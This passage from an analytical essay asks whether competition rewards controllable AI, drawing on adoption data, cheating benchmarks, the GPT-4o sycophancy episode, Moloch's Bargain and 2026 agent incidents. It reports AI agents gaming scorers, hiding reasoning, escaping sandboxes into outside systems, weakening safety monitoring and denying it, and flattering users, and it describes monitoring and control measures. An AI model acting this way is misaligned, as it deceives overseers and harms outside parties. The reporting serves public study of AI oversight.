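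Payment records are better evidence. Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and expense software, counts how many of its business customers pay each AI developer. In October 2025, 35.8% paid OpenAI and 14.3% paid Anthropic, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025). Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved ahead in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. By October it led by 44.8% to 40.6%, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). Ramp pays for this research and also sells software for managing AI bills, so it benefits when companies worry about those bills. The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* notes that Ramp's index is heavily American and doesn't measure how much companies spend.

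Many of Anthropic's new customers evidently put up with high bills and poor service to get the model they wanted. *Anthropic passes OpenAI in business adoption* mentions that Anthropic's service had recently deteriorated because the company was short of computing power, and that Uber had already spent its whole 2026 AI budget on Claude. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, warned that Anthropic earns more when customers use more of its model, even where a cheaper one would do.

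Customers mostly wanted AI for programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Code is a favourable case for the counterclaim, because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. Customer support, where a company may never hear about a wrong answer, grew from 0.8% of this spending in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to favour faster and cheaper models.

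Price matters, but less than one might expect. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that many businesses are sensitive to the cost of the best models, but it found no visible loss of customers at OpenAI or Anthropic. The two companies' top models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October, although the average price of AI use had fallen by 21% in a month. This spending mainly reflects the preferences of about 1% of businesses, mostly in technology, finance and technical services, which supply 80% of the two companies' revenue from Ramp's customers.

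Buyers can also abandon a bad model quickly. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of switching between the two companies' coding tools minimal. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reports that 16% of businesses paid both companies early in 2026, twice the share a year before. The October figures imply a further rise. The two companies' shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both. A company that already has both models can move its work as soon as it notices that one of them is disappointing.

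Businesses still seem to use AI when employees are at work. If agents worked around the clock, Sunday would account for about 14% of a week's use. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Sunday's share among Ramp's customers fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its share of ordinary card payments. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The evidence is stronger for starting than for supervising, because the timing shows that people were at work but not whether they checked what the AI did.

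### Do agents that cheat lose customers?

On 1 December 2026, the AI security start-up Gray Swan published a direct measure of dependability. One of the tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

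OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the most business customers.

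Money cannot explain all of the difference, although rich companies may be better at both training and selling models. Google is one of the richest companies in the world, yet its models' scores range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. SpaceXAI also has what Kharazian calls "an immense compute advantage". A well-funded developer can evidently release a model that cheats most of the time, so a low score probably reflects priorities as well as budget.

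It is much harder to show that low scores attract customers. The tracker did not exist when buyers made their choices, though they might have noticed cheating in their own work. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, after the latest adoption figures. SpaceXAI grew faster than any other developer in October, when its share of Ramp's customers rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Grok's cheating did not stop a large number of companies from trying it, though they may drop it later. A fair test would follow the same customers after the scores became public and compare models of similar ability and price.

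Small differences between the scores mean little. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the gap between Astra and Fable, but not for the gap between either of them and Grok.

A model can also do well on one kind of dependability and badly on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Fifteen different attacks had a 2.3% chance of succeeding against it, compared with 94.3% for the worst model, made by Nvidia. A buyer whose agents read email from strangers might reasonably care more about this test than about cheating.

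*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a British government test in July cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The AI Security Institute, which ran the test, counts any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's limits as cheating. It used another AI model to look for violations and treats its results as lower bounds because that model may miss some.

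Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety as well as ability. He joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is awkward because OpenAI leads the ranking, although Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the results. His hope is reasonable for cheating, because cheating damages the customer's own work. Once buyers can see the scores, a developer that reduces cheating can advertise the improvement.

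### The flattering update

Customers can also reward faults in an assistant. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it extremely sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy. Users posted conversations in which the model praised a deliberately terrible business idea and congratulated someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

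In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had limited flattery.

A small increase in the weight given to user ratings can make training favour flattery over honesty, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 8, while users give them 4 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 8.8 to 8.2. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 8.4 to 7.6. Training then pushes the model towards flattery in every similar conversation, even though the users and the main reward still give each answer the same scores.

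Before release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI trusted the trial and later called this the wrong decision. People in the trial had been more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day, the New York Times reported in November 2025, so the update was an improvement by the usual commercial measure.

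The withdrawal partly supports the counterclaim. The flattery was so crude that users publicly ridiculed it, and OpenAI could restore an older version within days because it controlled the model centrally. But a model that flattered people a little less would have kept much of the commercial benefit without the ridicule.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it had trained to be less sycophantic, and many users objected. Some found GPT-5 cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is hundreds of thousands of people in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Users had various reasons for liking GPT-4o, including its writing style, so their protests do not prove that they wanted flattery.

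Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received flattering advice about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. Part of the harm from the flattery these users preferred is an externality, because it falls on the other person in the conflict, who never chose the chatbot.

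Gray Swan's tracker now includes a test for sycophancy, so developers can detect it before release, which OpenAI failed to do. But users who like being flattered have no reason to look up the score.

### Moloch's Bargain

OpenAI's mistake involved only one model. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training AI to win over an audience makes it deceptive more generally. The title comes from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who uses the name Moloch for competition that makes everyone give up something they value.

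In the experiment, AI models wrote sales pitches for real products listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates for Congress, and social media posts about real news articles. For each task, the researchers used 1,024 products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters, and instructed them to be truthful.

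Another AI model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people, each with a different short biography. They read two competing messages about the same product, candidate or event, wrote down their thoughts and chose one message. El and Zou trained the model on the results in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to imitate the message the majority chose and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience members' thoughts, so that it could learn which parts of a message had worked.

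The researchers measured success by how often the trained model beat its untrained version, and used another AI model to check for false or harmful statements. The table shows the results of text feedback for false statements. The gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain | False before training | False after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
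| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False statements became more common in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama, and both models more often encouraged harmful behaviour on social media.

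The paper's best-known figures make the tradeoff look simpler than it was. The abstract pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's 6.3-point gain came with a 5.7% rise in deception. The abstract's election figures combine one model's gain in votes with the other model's rise in disinformation. Only the social media figures belong together, with Qwen's 7.5-point gain accompanied by a 189% rise in disinformation.

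These percentages are also increases over low starting rates. For Llama, the 14% rise in deceptive marketing means about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Qwen's rise on social media was much larger, from about 17 false posts to 49.

Some of the effects depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic facts such as age, income and education, training still made sales pitches more misleading and campaign statements more populist, but on average disinformation in campaign statements did not change and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The AI checker also made mistakes. In a small human review, it missed four of the ten posts that people judged harmful.

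To test one result on real people, the researchers showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama, and asked which made them more likely to buy. The participants chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost exactly the success rate in the simulation. This shows that the simulated audience could predict what real people find persuasive in ads. The participants did not buy anything, though, and the researchers did not run a similar test for elections or social media.

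A larger weakness is that the simulated customers made one choice and never received the product. Real customers can discover that the watch case isn't silicone, send it back and write an angry review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish false claims this way. The results therefore apply most to markets where buyers learn the truth late or not at all, such as elections and news, and less to a shop that depends on repeat customers.

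Even with these limits, the experiment and the GPT-4o update point to the same cause. Both rewarded a model for pleasing people who could not easily check what it wrote. In sales, the business does not bear most of the harm, but American law already prohibits deceptive advertising, so a regulator can make the business pay. AI companies can also refuse to take part. OpenAI's systems blocked the researchers from training one of its models on election material, though the researchers found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

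### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Their users mostly want conversation rather than a finished task, so a company can easily mistake a long conversation for a good one. Ouyang and colleagues warned in 2022 that a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, even if those people would not want that.

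Character.AI, which two former Google engineers founded in 2021, grew quickly by this measure. In 2023 investors valued it at $1 billion, and the company said active users spent about two hours a day with its characters. Many of them were teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become intensely attached to one of its chatbots, and other families later sued too. Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the lawsuits.

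The company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, about 3% of the 2023 valuation, subject to court approval. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot, and the company says it will not transfer the data of users under 18. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause of the bankruptcy, since companion chatbots are expensive to run and the company had much richer competitors.

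The penalty also came too late to affect some of the people who had profited. In August 2024, two months before the first lawsuit, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hire its founders, and much of that money went to the company's investors. By the time the company failed, it had little left to pay anyone it had harmed. Delay makes this judgment-proof problem worse, because an investor who expects to sell before the lawsuits arrive has little financial reason to pay for safeguards that would slow growth.

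OpenAI is much richer, so courts can make it pay more. The parents of a 16-year-old who had confided in GPT-4o sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his death, and the company now faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

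The commercial pressure continued after the first of these lawsuits. According to The New York Times, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that its safer new model was not connecting with users. He set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

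## AI models withheld from release in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld models that customers would have paid for, at least partly because they could not control them well enough. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that these models were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or gave a misleading version of it to whoever was checking. Some insiders thought the companies could fix this, while others wanted them to stop training new models.

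OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back "even when it costs us". It said it had already delayed training a recent model so that it could improve security.

On 28 September, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence because an agent that gives up halfway is not much use, so OpenAI was delaying a selling point to get more control. About seven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests. Outsiders can't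 tell how much the delay helped without a score for GPT-6.1.

### Agents in other people's systems

OpenAI became more cautious after a series of incidents that summer. In July it was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced to show their full ability. The models escaped the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised part of OpenAI's research network and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

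A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents searching American government websites also went beyond their instructions that summer.

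Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests.

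These incidents gave customers little reason to switch. Many happened in testing, so they did not damage customers' work, and the victims were outsiders such as Hugging Face. Customers who were still worried had no obviously safer supplier, since four of the leading developers had reported the same kind of failure.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards the attempts that succeed. This makes models much more capable, but Mills's sources worry that it also teaches them to get around rules when cheating earns a higher score. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many other jobs stayed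 paused until OpenAI had moved them to more secure computers, starting with safety research.

The strictest controls applied to Astra, which OpenAI was about to launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of the company's models to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

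The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI announced it on 25 September, hours after disclosing the incidents on government websites, but the immediate cause was a new failure in which an agent in training gained limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before staff stopped the work. This account comes from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account of what it had changed.

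OpenAI now trains its most advanced models with no connection to the internet, and uses teams of its strongest models to look for gaps in that isolation. It monitors all of these models' research work. A central "Control Room" can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if the Control Room fails. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically and security staff get an alert.

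The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35 seconds. In September, automated detection was quick, and people accounted for most of the response time. If detection took 15 minutes again, the new system would end a similar incident in about that time. OpenAI improved control by removing a human decision, which is easy to justify here because stopping a training job by mistake wastes only some computing time.

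OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, proposes structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning on the company's most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that AI is hard to analyse so rigorously because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

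The new controls have not solved the problem. ABC News reported that on 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI said one of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

### What weak control cost

OpenAI lost nearly four weeks of some of its most valuable training to the two pauses, and the largest run waited longer. Its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The same computers can therefore do about a sixth less of that work. OpenAI said it would not charge customers for the monitoring, so it pays this alignment tax itself.

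Anthropic, a close competitor, said at the time that it did not need to slow down, and it kept going while OpenAI paused. OpenAI later said that its decision to pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

There is much less evidence that OpenAI lost customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September, soon after its disclosures about the summer's incidents, because so many people were using Astra. OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares of Ramp's business customers both grew between April and October. They might have grown faster without the incidents, but any loss of customers was too small to show in these figures.

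OpenAI's executives still argue that caution is worthwhile. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that focusing on safety would have a downside but would preserve confidence in American AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, goes further in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), arguing that a technical lead will matter little if people, institutions and governments do not trust AI enough to adopt it, so safeguards are "part of the infrastructure" for adoption.

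So far, the pressure on OpenAI has come more from officials, its own researchers and the fear of a worse incident than from buyers. This is closer to Aschenbrenner's theory, in which alarmed outsiders block a release, than to the idea that controllability attracts customers. Although his job is to win over governments, Lehane may be right in the long run, and a breach far worse than the Medicare one could quickly change customers' minds.

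### The government's part

A government order also cut customers off from models they were already using. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department barred the company from supplying that model and another, Mythos 5, to any foreign national, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Export controls normally restrict what a company can send abroad, but this one also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

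The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, by Anthropic's account, officials were worried about reported methods of jailbreaking, or getting around the safeguards that prevent misuse. Anthropic thought the order might rest on a misunderstanding of some flaws in Fable 5. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted Congress to set out the process in law, as *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports.

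Two weeks later, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI initially released GPT-5.6 only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not believe this should become "the long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a political risk analysis firm.

A June executive order proposed a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. Just Security notes that the order disclaims any mandatory licence, and argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress. But a developer that refuses to cooperate now has to worry about an order like the one Anthropic received. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, as does *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from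 the left-leaning Center for American Progress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached a similar conclusion in June.

These steps did little to reward controllability. The government was concerned about misuse of Fable 5, but a jailbroken model can still be highly steerable, since it may do exactly what a malicious user asks. Better safeguards against jailbreaking are valuable, but they would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering Hugging Face's systems, because no outsider had misused those agents.

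The order was also easy to enforce because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled and could switch them off. This control made them easier to ban than downloadable models, which a developer cannot withdraw once they are published. RANE warns that such restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad, and several of the best Chinese models are available to download.

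A licensing system can reward control if developers know what they have to prove. California's driverless car permits come close to this, because companies know which agency decides and can see why it suspended a rival. The Trump administration reportedly finished its AI framework in early August but kept it secret, and Conner writes that which models it covers is still an open question. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Under such a system, a company may sensibly spend more on its relationship with the White House than on better monitoring.

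Politics may also have affected the decisions, since the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk three months before the export order. But OpenAI had much better relations with the administration and still had to limit GPT-5.6, which suggests that officials were genuinely worried about security. The limits affected only part of OpenAI's launch, though, whereas Anthropic lost models that customers were already using.

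### Models that never leave the company

The evidence from 2026 has a large gap, because a developer can profit from a model without releasing it, by using it to write code, run experiments and design the next model. If a company spends $10 billion a year on research and an unreleased model makes that research 20% more productive, the model is worth about $2 billion a year to the company even without customers. By withholding the model, the company gives up only the revenue from selling it.

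A company can also win publicity with a model it has not released. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used such a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and that another helped OpenAI generate proofs for hundreds of problems. Both companies showed what their technology could do without giving customers a chance to find its faults.

Most of the outside pressures described so far apply only to models sold as products. Customers cannot cancel subscriptions to a model that is not for sale, and insurers that cover businesses using AI do not assess it. The June executive order concerns access before release, so a model with no release date may escape review. The export order against Anthropic is an exception because it covered the company's foreign employees. Hugging Face could also, in principle, sue OpenAI whether or not the model was a product.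 But a victim has to learn about an incident before it can sue, and Australia's government took about three months to learn about the Medicare breach.

The Hugging Face incident also shows that an unreleased model can harm outsiders. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible was a research model about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and that OpenAI never intended to release it.

According to Mills, some people at the companies still think the answer is for developers to use their strongest models only internally and give outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. This would keep the full models away from criminals, and a few thousand employees are easier to monitor than hundreds of millions of users. However, employees can give a model access that no customer would. OpenAI's document describes the move from isolated research to everyday use by staff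 as a major change in risk, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. A faulty model with this access could interfere with the systems meant to monitor it.

Internal use also widens the gap between what the developer can do and what everyone else can do or check. The public would have to rely on the company's word about models that only its employees had used, while some of those employees fear that their executives will put profit ahead of safety.

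OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model rated Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, executives can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. In November the company announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four outside research organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, work on site to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring. This is an improvement on reading the company's own reports, but the access is voluntary and OpenAI could later withdraw it.

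Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argues that voluntary reports have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate incidents and more visibility into how companies use models internally. OpenAI supports requiring developers to notify victims promptly in writing when a model breaks into their systems during development. Such a law would at least make it harder for a developer to hide an internal failure from the people it harms.

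### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. It promised more regular reports on risk instead, and separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

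Critics think Anthropic gave in to competition. In a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, they called it "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers cited the February decision and had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Anthropic's reason is the speed-pressure argument applied to a whole company, so the critics are right that competition changed its policy. That doesn't mean the company stopped caring about safety. A promise that managers would break under pressure offers little protection, and admitting this may be more honest than keeping the promise as written policy. But the old promise was meant to bind Anthropic exactly when pausing became expensive, and without it outsiders have only the company's assurance that it may hold back.

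In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model that posed a critical risk if another developer had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). Even so, OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026. The pauses were short and followed specific failures, so they don't show that it would stop for a year if a problem took that long to solve.

Both companies now want all developers to slow down together. Altman told Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, that the industry needed to put competition aside to deal with safety. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They argue that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety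 checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). This argument is hard to reconcile with Lehane's claim that safeguards help a company win. If safeguards attracted enough customers to pay for a long pause, OpenAI would have less need for its rivals to pause too.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using perplexity as a shared measure for such limits. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight, and better models score lower. Once a model's perplexity fell below an agreed score, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, starting with how well people could monitor the model. This would also apply to unreleased models, since a developer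 can measure perplexity during training. But perplexity measures ability, not control, and OpenAI has not specified what score would trigger the check or what a developer would have to do to pass it.

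## Economic models of competition and misaligned AI

Safeguards might help a company win in one kind of market and hold it back in another. Economists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of several such markets. Because these models are explicit, readers can see which assumptions lead to optimistic or pessimistic results.

### Two advisers and a judge

The most hopeful model comes from Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They assume that every AI provider has aims of its own and builds a model that nudges users towards them. The user knows how each model behaves, consults one or more of them, and then does what is best for her. Collina and colleagues show that she can do as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model if her interests lie within the mix of the providers' interests:

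user's payoff ≈ *w*₁ × provider 1's payoff + *w*₂ × provider 2's payoff + … + a constant

The weights (*w*₁, *w*₂ and so on) cannot be negative, and the two sides must stay close whatever the user does and whatever the facts are. No single provider has to share the user's goals.

In their two-provider example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant who is guilty with probability two thirds. She has two advisers who both know the truth, one working for the prosecution and one for the defence.

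| Verdict | Prosecution's payoff | Defence's payoff | Judge's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict a guilty person | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Convict an innocent person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Acquit a guilty person | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Acquit an innocent person | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The prosecution always wants a conviction and the defence always wants an acquittal, so neither shares the judge's aims. But in every row their payoffs add up to hers.

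If each adviser behaves as though the other did not exist, the judge does badly. The prosecution tells her nothing, because a judge who knows only that guilt is likely will convict. The defence vouches for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. Half of the people it vouches for are then innocent, which is just enough for her to acquit them all, since she acquits when the odds are even. She averages 1.67 points, the same as she would get by convicting everyone without listening to either adviser.

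Competition changes this once the prosecution notices what the defence is doing. The prosecution gets 2 points for each conviction, but only a third of cases end in one, so it averages 0.67. If it always told the judge the truth, she would convict every guilty defendant and it would average 1.33. It therefore switches to telling the truth, the defence can no longer mislead the judge, and she gets the maximum of 2 points.

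The argument works whenever the payoffs add up this way. If the user is getting less than she could, the providers together are also getting less than they could, so at least one of them would gain by becoming honest. In a Nash equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing course alone, the user must therefore be doing as well as possible. If the two sides of the formula can differ by up to *ε*, she may lose up to 2*ε*. A version in which the user tries all the models and then picks one, roughly as a business does when it buys AI after a trial period, gives the same guarantee with fewer assumptions.

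### A bias that every provider shares

Collina and colleagues also describe a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. With invented numbers, the example shows what goes wrong when the providers share a bias. There are two companies, and each one's payoff is the patient's health, plus 0.2 if the doctor prescribes its drug. The two payoffs average the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug the doctor chooses. If every patient needs one of the drugs, the 0.1 is constant and the doctor gets honest advice.

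But some patients need neither drug. For them the average payoff favours a prescription by 0.1, and no constant removes this, since the bonus applies to only some of the doctor's options. The best constant lies halfway between the two cases and leaves an error of 0.05, so the guarantee now allows a loss of up to 0.1. If the companies share equally the patients who would be 0.05 better off without a drug, each would lose 0.1 in sales on average by being honest and gain only 0.05 in patients' health, so both will keep quiet.

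A third drug company would not help much, because it would also prefer a prescription to none. A health insurer that saves money when patients go without drugs would help a lot, even though it is just as self-interested. The doctor needs providers biased in different directions, so the number of companies in a market is a poor measure of its safety.

AI developers probably share some biases. If they all train their models to win users' approval, all of the models may learn to flatter or mislead, as in *Moloch's Bargain*. Competition would then not help users, because they would have no honest assistant to switch to.

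In Collina and colleagues' more optimistic account of misalignment, every developer aims at what the user wants but misses in a random direction, so the errors tend to cancel out if they are independent. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten possible situations, 415 providers would be enough to bring the average within 0.1 of the user's payoff with 95% confidence. This is a worst-case figure, and far fewer might be enough. But only a handful of companies make leading models, and they train on much of the same text and copy each other's methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

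The experiments are more encouraging. In one, an AI model with a particular prompt stood in for the user and judged 1,000 moral scenarios, while 100 rewordings of the prompt stood in for imperfect providers. The best weighted mix of the 100 had about half the error of the best single one. For film ratings by real people, the best mix cut the error by more than 70%, although a plain average did worse than the best single model. Mixes of nine language models also matched people's answers to opinion polls better than any one model. These tests show that a suitable mix often exists, which is only half of what the theory needs. In small simulations of the competition itself, with up to six providers, the results met or exceeded the theoretical guarantee, and adding a second provider often helped the user considerably.

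Collina and colleagues call their analysis "highly stylized". Its most demanding assumption is that the user knows how each model will behave and draws the right conclusions from its responses. In the trial, the prosecution gains from honesty only because the judge can tell that it has become honest. The analysis also assumes that providers care only about what the user does, not how long she spends talking to their models, so it leaves out the main incentive for providers of companion chatbots, which is to prolong conversations.

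### One model for everybody

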